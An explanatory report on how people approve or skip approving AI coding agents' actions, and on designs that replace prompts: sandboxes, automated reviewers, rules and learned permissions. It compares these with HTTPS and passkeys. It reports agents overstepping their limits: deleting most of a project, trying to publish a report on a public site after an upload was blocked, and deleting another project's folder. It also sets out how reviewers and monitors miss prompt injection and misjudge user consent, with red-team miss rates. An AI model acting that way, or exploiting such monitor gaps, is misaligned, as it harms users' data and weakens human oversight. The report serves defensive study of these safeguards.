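Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one kind of action, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of a problem. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and how freely they approved actions. Developers who worked on systems whose failure could injure someone also reported more approvals without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action.

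These are correlations in a sample of volunteers, so they can't show that learning about incidents makes anybody careless. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that reading "horror stories" had made him more cautious. Still, the correlations give little support to the hope that warning people about agents will be enough to make them read the prompts. Adams and Sasse thought that education would help with passwords, but people choose passwords only occasionally, while these prompts may come every few minutes.

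### When approval ends in damage

Public reports of damage suggest that switching approval prompts off is a bigger problem than misreading them. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them, someone suffered confirmed harm, such as a deleted project or a wiped drive. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness that could lead to harm.

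User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had gone through automatically, for instance because the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which lets an agent do anything without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision. The two groups overlap slightly.

In one report, a user wanted the coding agent Cursor to clean up duplicate files, and he disabled its deletion protection because it was in the way. The agent later deleted 90% of his project. Saltzer described this kind of workaround in 1973.

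The collection can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions ran that way without trouble. People are also more likely to post about a spectacular loss than about one that a prompt prevented. The reports are more reliable about which settings users chose than about why they chose them. Zhong and colleagues attribute the choice to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts a session, which fits what developers say in surveys, but some users may just have wanted the agent to work overnight.

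Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, while 31% involved damage that was easy to fix. Clearer wording might have helped in the 31 cases with uninformative prompts, but it could not have helped users who had arranged never to see a prompt.

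## What can replace constant approval prompts?

Most people miss a rare dangerous command among many harmless ones, so developers have looked for ways to ask for approval less often. Four designs differ in what they require of the user and how they fail.

| Design | What the user has to do | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | Decide in advance what the agent can reach | The agent does damage inside the limits, or the user removes them because they block ordinary work |
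| Automated review | Let a second AI system judge each action | The reviewer misses a danger, or mistakes a vague request for permission |
| Rules set in advance | Predict which kinds of action she will want | The rules are too broad, or put off the decision |
| Fewer, better prompts | Make some decisions that software can reuse | She approves too much, and the software repeats her mistake |

### Limiting what an agent can reach

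A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network connections a program can use, so an agent can't exceed those limits just because it misunderstood its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can usually touch only the current project.

A sandbox is enough for most of an agent's work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, in which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission to go beyond it, often for ordinary things like a network request.

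But 720 prompts are still enough to annoy people. Trębacz and colleagues found that some users switched the sandbox off, while a sizeable minority let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside it. One settings file allowed Codex to start another Codex session with no restrictions. Anthropic similarly complains that somebody has to configure each new ability in a sandbox, and that anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

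OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, recommends widening the sandbox a little at a time, for example by adding one folder or allowing one precise command. Even a precise rule can permit more than it appears to. For instance, `cargo test`, one of the guide's examples, builds a program before testing it, so it can run the same set-up scripts in outside code as `cargo build`.

A sandbox also doesn't block actions just because the user wouldn't want them. An agent allowed to edit everything in a project can delete the only copy of a file there.

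### How automated review works

Both companies now let a second AI system make many of the decisions a sandbox can't settle. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to update a shared project and goes to lunch. In auto mode, its work goes through these steps:

1. A probe scans what the agent is about to read, such as a web page, for prompt injection, which is planted text that tries to give the agent new instructions. If the text looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text.
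2. Auto mode allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. It also allows edits inside the project, because the user can review them later. It follows her own narrow permissions but sets aside very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python code.
3. A classifier checks everything else before it happens. A quick first pass leans towards blocking. If it objects, a slower second pass reasons about the action and decides.
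4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way or ask the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If nobody is there to ask, it stops.

The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic described a case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

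The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text it has read. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and instructions planted in the text can't reach the classifier directly. But when an agent cancels a job by name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

The second pass makes auto mode much less annoying but also less safe. In Anthropic's tests, it reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, so the true miss rate after the second pass could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off for an automated code reviewer, because people bypass a defence that is slow or noisy.

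In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

With OpenAI's Auto-review, Codex works in a sandbox, and a separate agent approves or denies its requests to go beyond it. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer also receives the main agent's visible messages and relevant text from files and tools, which gives it more context but also more exposure to planted instructions. Auto-review stops Codex after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial for one attempt at that exact action, although the reviewer may deny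 it again.

In a breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions, an automated reviewer approved 713 of 720 permission requests. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the remaining seven and asked the user about the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer's 99% approval rate on actions that users had already approved, so the rate shows only that the reviewer rarely interrupts, not that the actions were safe. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial examples in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Testers also misled it into approving commands, and it doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox.

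### What outside tests found

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing it by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

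Anthropic didn't report how many harmless actions the stronger classifier blocked, so some of the improvement could have come from blocking more actions overall. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary work either. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates but describes open problems, including what counts as a user's authorisation and how early to block a risky change. Neither company disclosed whether Anthropic paid for the work. Apollo sells its own monitoring product for agents and was seeking more testing work like this.

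Anthropic commissioned a second test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

This comparison mostly reflects differences between the models, not the reviewers. With all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. In Codex, Auto-review cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is better evidence that automated review works than the 0% rate for Claude with auto mode.

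The zero is also less certain than it would be with 720 independent tests, because the attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. Even if none of the 72 works, about 4% of similar scenarios still could. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

The attacks also hadn't been tailored to auto mode, since Trajectory Labs had refined them against an older Claude model. Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he claimed worked 80% of the time.

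An earlier independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested whether auto mode blocked actions that users hadn't authorised. It gave Claude Code tasks with a clear purpose but unclear limits. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't check. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and the test came before Anthropic's improvements, so 81% is a poor guide to ordinary use today. But the result points to the same weakness in judging consent that Anthropic had found.

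Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The auto mode percentage would also be lower if the safety systems simply flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

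On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It would email administrators of Enterprise accounts before changing the default for those accounts. Since people often keep a default, many users who had approved each action would now rely on auto mode's automated check.

Anthropic's published results cover only Claude Code. They may not apply as well to the other apps, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but someone using Claude for email can't take back a sent message. People using those apps may also be less able to recognise a mistake in time.

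### Rules written in advance

Users who don't want a machine to decide for them could set rules before the agent starts. Yan's August 2026 experiment with an imaginary assistant compared this with two other designs. One group of participants answered a prompt for each of 18 actions. A second group set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for four kinds of action. For the third group, a model allowed eight of the actions automatically and asked about the other ten.

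| | Approve every action | Model decides what to ask | User sets rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimated that the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people with rules than among people asked to approve every action, with a margin of error from 8 to 32 points. The difference between the rules group and the model-assisted group was less certain. People with rules felt no less in control than the others.

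The rules rarely let an unrequested action through. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked, because they had mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask".

It makes sense to choose "ask" when a category includes both wanted and unwanted actions. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the unwanted lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had requested. None of the tasks in this experiment needed private information, so a "never" rule on it would have blocked only unrequested access. The participants couldn't have known this, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" while only ten chose "never".

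The experiment has some weaknesses. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group after the random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. The experiment also covered only a single imaginary day. Rules take time to set only once, so they might save more time over several months, and people might learn to write better ones.

In real use, the rules would also depend on software recognising what each tool does. When Yan simulated "never" rules with a classifier that sorts tools by their consequences, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked. The participants didn't face this problem because Yan had checked beforehand how each action was sorted.

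The model-assisted group also shows a limit of automated review. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved 46% of them. When a reviewer passes every doubtful action to the user, the outcome still depends on the user's judgment. Auto mode and Auto-review avoid some of this by having the agent look for another way first.

### Fewer and better prompts

Software could also learn from a user's earlier answers and ask only when it is unsure. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people trained an imaginary assistant to share their personal data with tools such as a travel booking service. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

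They then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from her previous answers, her background and the answers of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. When it made only its most confident predictions, it was right 94.4% of the time. Out of 100 requests, it would then decide only 26, get one or two of those wrong, and leave the user with 74 prompts.

In the data, 69% of the answers were to share, so a program that always shared would be right that often. This makes the 85.1% less impressive. For a user with no history, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than that program would be. With answers about one to four tasks, the model reached 77.7%.

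Wu and colleagues also tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. More than half of the participants' answers applied to one occasion, so the test left out the cases where people wanted to be asked again. The model did worst on some of the most sensitive data, such as payment details, where it was right 59.1% of the time. Most of its mistakes there were withholding data the user would have shared, which is annoying but safer than the reverse.

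A model that perfectly predicts whether users would share their data can still make bad decisions, because users sometimes misjudge what a task needs. When participants wrongly believed a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time, so a model that learns from those answers will overshare on their behalf.

Another approach is to make each answer cover more actions. When an agent wants to search a sales folder for prices, an ordinary prompt may offer a choice between allowing this search and allowing the search tool everywhere. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a prototype that also offers choices in between, such as allowing any search within the sales folder. If the agent later tries to search the user's whole home folder, ConLeash prompts the user again.

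Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts, and fifteen preferred ConLeash. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Because ConLeash's permissions were limited, people could answer fewer prompts without giving the agent unrestricted use of a tool. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of actions under permissions people had already granted.

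Users could also type a rule in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending a tax form to anyone. ConLeash turned 45 of their 48 rules into limits it enforced, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". These rules were easier to get right than Yan's broad categories, perhaps because people wrote them for a specific task.

The main results concern what people chose and preferred, not whether they denied more unwanted actions. The researchers recruited the sixteen participants through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and most already used agents every day. An office worker using an agent for the first time might find the extra options confusing.

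Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions and counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of them, while auto mode stopped six. But going beyond an earlier permission isn't necessarily harmful, and auto mode isn't designed to detect it. ConLeash's detections made up nearly one in five of the 1,435 actions in those sessions, and interrupting users that often could bring back much of the fatigue ConLeash is meant to reduce.

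### What people lose when they stop approving

An approval prompt at least shows who agreed to an action. If an agent in auto mode deletes a customer's records, the user may have agreed only to a general task, and may not have chosen auto mode. Companies that use auto mode still hold people responsible. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto: "Ultimately, you’re still responsible for what happens."

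That rule is reasonable if the engineer could have prevented the damage, and much less reasonable if the company told her to rely on the automated check. But clicking "allow" on a command she couldn't understand didn't give her much control either, and mainly left a record that made her easier to blame.

Without prompts, people also lose track of what the agent did. Even someone who skims the prompts may notice that the agent is working in the wrong folder. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed changes to review in the morning. He could read the finished code, but it wouldn't necessarily show which private files the agent had opened or what it had tried and abandoned. A short summary of the agent's actions outside the project would provide some of this information.

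Finally, the agent may do something permissible that nobody asked for. In one session that Li and colleagues replayed, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as a routine file operation. A classifier that looks for serious danger will let through many smaller actions that the user would have declined. Each may be easy to fix, but the user has to find out about it first.

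### Which decisions should stay with a person?

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, and reviewing plans also makes better use of their judgement. For example, a user may know that the company is about to drop the feature, which no classifier could work out from a command. A useful plan would also set limits, such as which folders the agent may change and how much it may spend.

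Approving a plan shouldn't count as approving every command that might carry it out. Anthropic's classifier makes this mistake with vague requests. Some actions still need a separate decision, especially if they can't be undone or affect someone else. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

The customers Vorwerck interviewed, whom Anthropic chose as success stories, keep human review for similar kinds of actions. The engineer at Nuro checks each comment Claude writes on a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at the health company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. The engineer at Gusto approves each action by hand when an agent works on the company's live systems.

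For smaller actions that users can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which they can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. This would keep users informed without making the agent wait for an answer.

If only a few decisions reach the user, she has time to think about them. Reading 720 prompts for five seconds each takes an hour. In the same hour, she could spend 20 minutes on each of three questions. But fewer prompts won't be enough if they don't explain the problem. The people in Yan's experiment who approved 46% of the flagged actions saw the same descriptions as everyone else. A prompt that also explained why the reviewer had stopped the action might help them decide, though Yan didn't test this.

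## How did the safe choice become the easy one on the web?

Sandboxes and automated reviewers are meant to protect people while requiring little effort from them. Web browsers have done this on a far larger scale with encrypted connections, which nearly every page now uses, and have partly done it with passkeys, which replace passwords. Both histories help show which AI safeguards could become equally convenient.

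### Encrypted connections

When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, someone on the network, such as a stranger on a café's wifi, can read the page or change it on the way. HTTPS encrypts the connection. A site needs a certificate to offer HTTPS.

Until the mid-2010s, a site's owner usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to replace it before it expired. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated the work. Software on the site's server requests a certificate and proves that it controls the site's address, for instance by placing a file there for Let's Encrypt to check. The software then installs the certificate and renews it when necessary, and visitors don't have to do anything.

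Site owners also had more and more reason to switch. In 2014, Google began to give encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search results, and browsers later reserved some features, such as finding a visitor's location, for encrypted pages. Google's own browser, Chrome, put pressure on unencrypted sites in stages:

| Year | What Chrome did |
| --- | --- |
| 2017 | Labelled unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers |
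| 2018 | Labelled all unencrypted pages |
| 2021 | Tried the encrypted version first when a user typed an address |
| 2022 | Offered an optional warning before any unencrypted connection |
| 2023 | Tried the encrypted version even when a link pointed to the unencrypted one |
| 2026 | Turned the warning on by default |

The Chromium Blog post *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016) announced the 2017 labels as part of a long-term plan to label every unencrypted site, so site owners had plenty of notice.

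*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reported that encrypted connections rose from about 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. These figures can't separate the effect of free certificates from that of pressure by browsers and search engines, since both came in the same years. The two probably depended on each other, because browser warnings do little good if a site's owner can't afford a certificate, and a busy owner who can get one free still has no deadline for switching. When Google contacted the companies responsible for most of the remaining unencrypted page loads, it found that for many of them the switch wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention".

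The encrypted share has hardly risen since 2020. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers use for their settings page. Millions of networks use the same address, so it has no single owner who could get a certificate for it. On Linux, leaving out private addresses raises the encrypted share from 84% to nearly 97%.

Google made the warning the default in October 2026, as planned. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on October 21 that Chrome now asks all users for permission before it makes an insecure connection. The older "Not Secure" label was easy to overlook and appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data.

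The new warning is a permission prompt, and Google made it rare because frequent prompts could cause approval fatigue. Chrome shows it once per site, and again only if the user hasn't visited for at least two weeks. It doesn't show it for private addresses, where the owner often has no easy way to use HTTPS. According to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. A developer who uses Claude Code can get more prompts in a day than most Chrome users will in a month.

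Thompson and colleagues don't report how many people turned back at the warning during Google's trial, so it is unclear how well the warning works. But Google could make the warning this rare only because site owners had already moved nearly all web traffic to HTTPS. A few years earlier, when 5–10% of traffic was still unencrypted, Google wrote that the web "isn't quite ready" for such a default, in an announcement reposted as *Google Chrome moving towards HTTPS by default*.

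### Passkeys

A passkey is a pair of linked keys, like those in PGP. The private key stays with the user, on her device or in an account that copies it between her devices, and the website stores the public key. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) describes how she signs in:

1. She clicks "Sign in with passkey", and the site sends her device a challenge, a fresh piece of random data.
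2. The device checks that she is there by asking for a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
3. It signs the challenge with the private key.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key and lets her in.

Each passkey works only at the address of the site it was made for, so a user's device won't use her bank's passkey on a criminal's copy of the site at a similar address. The browser checks the address every time, a task that Herley estimated would take each user 365 minutes a year.

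Whitten and Tygar's participants often chose the wrong key in PGP, but someone with a passkey never has to handle a key. *SSH-Passkeys* (2025) tested passkeys for logging in to remote servers, where programmers often manage key pairs by hand. In a randomized study, passkeys reduced security errors by 83% compared with ordinary key pairs, and a much larger proportion of people finished the task.

Passkeys can also save time. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind them, collects figures from companies that offer them. Its *Passkey Index* (2025) covered nine companies, including Amazon, Google and PayPal. Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds* gives the results for 15 services in 2026.

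| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sign-ins that used a passkey | 26% | 36% |
| Success rate with a passkey | 93% | 93% |
| Success rate with other methods | 63% | 78% |
| Average time saved per sign-in | 23 seconds | 27 seconds |

These figures make passkeys look somewhat better than they are. Companies that belong to the group promoting passkeys supplied the 2025 data in a confidential survey. The slower methods that year included codes sent by text message or email, which take time to arrive, so someone whose browser fills in a saved password would save less time with a passkey. Some of the rise from 26% to 36% may also have occurred because the set of participating companies changed. The best evidence that passkeys improve security is that all eight services that measured phishing in 2026 reported fewer successful attacks after introducing them.

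Passkey adoption is well behind availability. About 90% of active accounts in the 2026 index could have a passkey, but only 42% of those did. *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability* (McConvey, 2026) reports data from the password manager Dashlane in which passkeys made up only 28% of sign-ins to Google, where they are the default. Dashlane's customers already have software that fills in their passwords, so they may have less reason to switch than other people.

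Knowing about passkeys isn't enough to make people use them. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of security professionals by two companies that sell login products. In it, 87% knew about passkeys but 43% still signed in to work with a password, though many of them probably had to use whatever their employer had set up. Well-timed suggestions seem to help. In a randomized trial with 3,680 people on a healthcare platform, described in *Moving Beyond Passwords* (Reittinger, Glas and Pernul, 2026), nudges significantly increased adoption when they appeared at the right points.

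Recovery remains difficult, because a user who loses the only device holding a passkey also loses the passkey. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) notes that copying passkeys between devices solves this but makes the user dependent on a provider such as Apple or Google. Apple has introduced a way to export passkeys, but moving them to another provider is still not seamless, according to Waichulis, a security columnist for 9to5Mac. Most sites also still accept a password as a fallback, so a criminal who can't phish the passkey can phish the password instead.

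Passkeys also do badly by Saltzer and Schroeder's standard that a safeguard should match the user's mental image. Daffalla, Myers and colleagues (2026) had 31 people investigate suspicious activity on Google, PayPal and LinkedIn accounts in a laboratory. According to a summary by Fame Systems, most couldn't tell that an attacker who knew the password had added his own passkey. Hiding the keys made signing in easier but left people with little idea what to look for after a break-in.

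### What made the safe route convenient?

Four conditions seem to explain most of this progress, and HTTPS meets them more fully than passkeys do.

| Condition | HTTPS | Passkeys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user has little to decide | The browser and the site encrypt the connection without asking her | Her device checks the address, but she has to set up the passkey first |
| The safe route costs almost nothing | Certificates are free and renew automatically | Signing in is quick, but recovery and moving can be hard |
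| A few companies can change the default | Browser makers | Apple, Google, Microsoft and large websites |
| Pressure rises in stages | Labels, then automatic upgrades, then a warning | Optional at first, with passwords disappearing later |

Two cases can't prove that all four are necessary, and passkeys' newness could explain some of the difference, since the FIDO Alliance introduced them only in 2022. But the pattern is plausible, because HTTPS reached nearly everyone without visitors having to choose it, while passkeys have stalled mainly where people have to enrol or give up a familiar fallback. Some companies are now removing the choice. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* that Yahoo Japan will make passkeys compulsory by spring 2027.

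A gatekeeper such as a browser maker can change the whole web quickly. In December 2026, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates that depend on a certain kind of key from March 15, 2027. El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas* estimated that this affects about 25% of current certificates, but over 99% of those expire before the deadline. Most sites can therefore comply at their next renewal. Few visitors should notice the change, which would once have required manual work across a large part of the web.

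But a gatekeeper may choose the safeguard that suits its own business. Corbado, a passkey company, argues that Apple and Google have used their 99% share of the mobile market to push passkeys that sync through their own services. Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication* reports Corbado's claim that this is partly why under 5% of bank customers activate the more secure kind, which stays on a separate hardware device.

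### Limits on what an agent can reach

A sandbox could meet the same conditions fairly well. The user still gets her finished work, and the operating system enforces the limits without asking her about each action. A few companies make the most popular coding agents, so they can change the default for many people, as Anthropic did with auto mode.

The burden on users is harder to reduce. In OpenAI's illustrative breakdown, 7.2% of Codex's actions needed permission to leave the sandbox, so a user whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would get 72 prompts if she had to answer every request herself. Chrome kept its warnings well below 3% of page loads, partly by asking once per site instead of once per visit. An agent could similarly ask once about a website it needs for a project and remember the answer while the project is active.

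Developers of programming tools could reduce the number further. If each tool came with a list of the folders and websites it needs, the sandbox could allow those and block everything else. Users would then have fewer decisions to make, because a much smaller number of toolmakers would have made them once for everyone. Somebody would have to check the lists, though, because the developer of a malicious tool could list far more than it needs.

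The order of the steps matters too. A company could first label sessions that run without limits, then make the sandbox the default for new projects, and add firm warnings only once most tools work inside the sandbox. If the company started with the warnings, many users would probably turn the sandbox off, as some Codex users already have.

The comparison is limited because visitors gain nothing from a page being unencrypted, whereas an agent can do more without a sandbox. Some people will therefore always have a good reason to leave the sandbox. Having it on by default can still protect everyone else, provided that leaving it for one task doesn't turn it off permanently.

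### Why refusals are different

HTTPS stops eavesdroppers and passkeys stop thieves, while both let the user reach the page or account she wanted. An AI system's refusal stops the user herself, so making it faster or more automatic doesn't make it more convenient for her.

AI companies also have less power over their users than Chrome has over websites. A site owner who ignores Chrome's warnings may lose visitors and can't easily reach them through another browser, whereas a chatbot user can quickly download an open-weight model instead. If a company tightens its filter in stages, each stage gives users another reason to switch.

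Chrome put a burden on site owners largely to protect their visitors, and nearly all of them accepted it once certificates were free and Chrome put a warning label on sites that didn't comply. So refusals don't fail simply because they protect someone other than the user. People will follow a rule that protects others if following it takes little money or effort and they can still do what they set out to do. A man who wants to read his partner's messages can't do that within the rule, because what he wants is the harm it is meant to prevent. But many honest users who meet a refusal could still finish their work if the company offered them another way to do it.

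### A security analyst's shortest route

Suppose an analyst finds a suspicious script on a colleague's laptop and wants to know what it does. Analyzing it by hand would take her an hour. Using an open-weight model would take 30 minutes of one-time setup, plus 20 minutes per script. These times are invented.

The company that runs her usual chatbot could respond in three ways. It could refuse outright. It could give a partial answer, like a safe completion, that identifies the kind of script and explains how to contain it, which leaves her with 25 minutes of work. Or it could offer trusted access, which loosens safeguards for users who have proved who they are and what work they do. Applying would take her 30 minutes, and each script would then take 5 minutes.

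| What the company offers | Her shortest route for one script | Her shortest route for ten scripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bare refusal | Open-weight model, 50 minutes | Open-weight model, 230 minutes |
| A partial answer | Finish by hand, 25 minutes | Open-weight model, 230 minutes |
| An approved account | Apply and ask the chatbot, 35 minutes | Apply and ask the chatbot, 80 minutes |

After a bare refusal, her best option is to leave immediately. With the partial answer, staying is faster if she only needs an occasional script, but if she expects to need more than six, setting up the open-weight model saves her time. With the approved account, staying is fastest in both cases.

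If approval takes two days and the script is spreading now, she will instead use the open-weight model today, as Hugging Face's team did when it was attacked. Once she has set that model up, applying for the account saves her time only if she expects more than two further scripts. The company would do better to suggest the account before she needs it, such as when she first asks for help with ordinary security work.

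An attacker who wants help with his own script can also set up the open-weight model in 30 minutes, whichever policy the company chooses. A bare refusal therefore delays the analyst without delaying the attacker any more than offering approved accounts would. An approved account gives the analyst a quicker route, which the attacker can't use unless he fools the identity check or takes over an approved account. The company could make takeovers harder by requiring approved users to sign in with a passkey.

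## When does making access harder protect people?

The analyst with the suspicious script would spend 30 minutes applying for an approved account. This is an example of friction, the time, effort or disclosure a safeguard requires before a user gets what she asked for. Much friction is wasteful, but a short delay can stop someone acting on impulse, and a company can learn something about the people willing to complete a longer application.

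### Sorting people by what they will put up with

Economists call a deliberate burden of this kind an ordeal. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, considered how a government can direct aid to poor people when it can't easily tell who is poor. It could make the aid tiresome to collect, for instance by making people queue. A well-paid person may lose more by queuing than the aid is worth to him, while someone with very little money will wait. The time spent queuing is wasted, but the queue can still be worthwhile if it gets more of the aid to people who need it.

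*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016), a field experiment in Indonesia, compared villages that enrolled households automatically with villages where households had to apply, using the same asset test in both. Aid recipients were substantially poorer in the villages that required applications, largely because better-off families expected to fail the test and didn't apply. Making the application slightly harder did not improve the targeting further.

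Making access harder can also keep out people who should get through. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied the closure of some US Social Security Administration offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. The closures reduced the number of recipients nearby by 16%, with the largest effect on applicants with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. They also made the programme worse at reaching the people it was meant for.

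This problem is harder for AI safeguards because a welfare office wants to admit the people who most want the aid, while the person who most wants dangerous information may be an attacker. The table uses invented figures for the most effort each person would put into getting an answer.

| Person | Most effort he or she would spend | Faced with a 30-minute form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A teenager after a shocking answer | 5 minutes | Gives up |
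| A nurse with a routine question about overdoses | 10 minutes | Gives up |
| A security tester checking a client's system | 20 hours | Completes it |
| A criminal planning a break-in | 200 hours | Completes it |

The form stops the teenager, but it also stops the nurse, and the criminal fills it in. If *h* is the most an honest user would spend and *a* is the most an attacker would spend, a cost *c* that is the same for everyone separates them only when

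*a* < *c* < *h*.

For the tester and the criminal, *a* is 200 hours and *h* is 20. No value of *c* works, because any form long enough to stop the criminal would also stop the tester.

The company needs a safeguard that takes the criminal more effort to pass than the tester. Suppose an identity check takes the tester two hours, because she already has an employer and a record of published work, while the criminal would need 300 hours to build or steal a similar record. The tester would apply, and the criminal would look elsewhere. The nurse would still give up, so the company shouldn't require the check for her question.

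Waiting is a particularly bad way to create that difference. It burdens a busy doctor more than someone with a free evening. The welfare queue was meant to deter people whose time was scarce, but here that deters the wrong people. Attackers can also share a jailbreak once one of them has done the work, while each nurse who needs an answer has to wait for it.

### Two medicines that became harder to buy

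In September 1998, the UK limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. The limit made buying a large amount less convenient, but not impossible.

Hawton and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol*, compared deaths in England and Wales after the reduction in pack sizes with the earlier trend. They estimated 17 fewer paracetamol deaths per quarter (margin of error 9 to 25) among cases that coroners recorded as suicide or undetermined, a fall of 43%. That is about 765 fewer deaths over the 45 quarters after the change.

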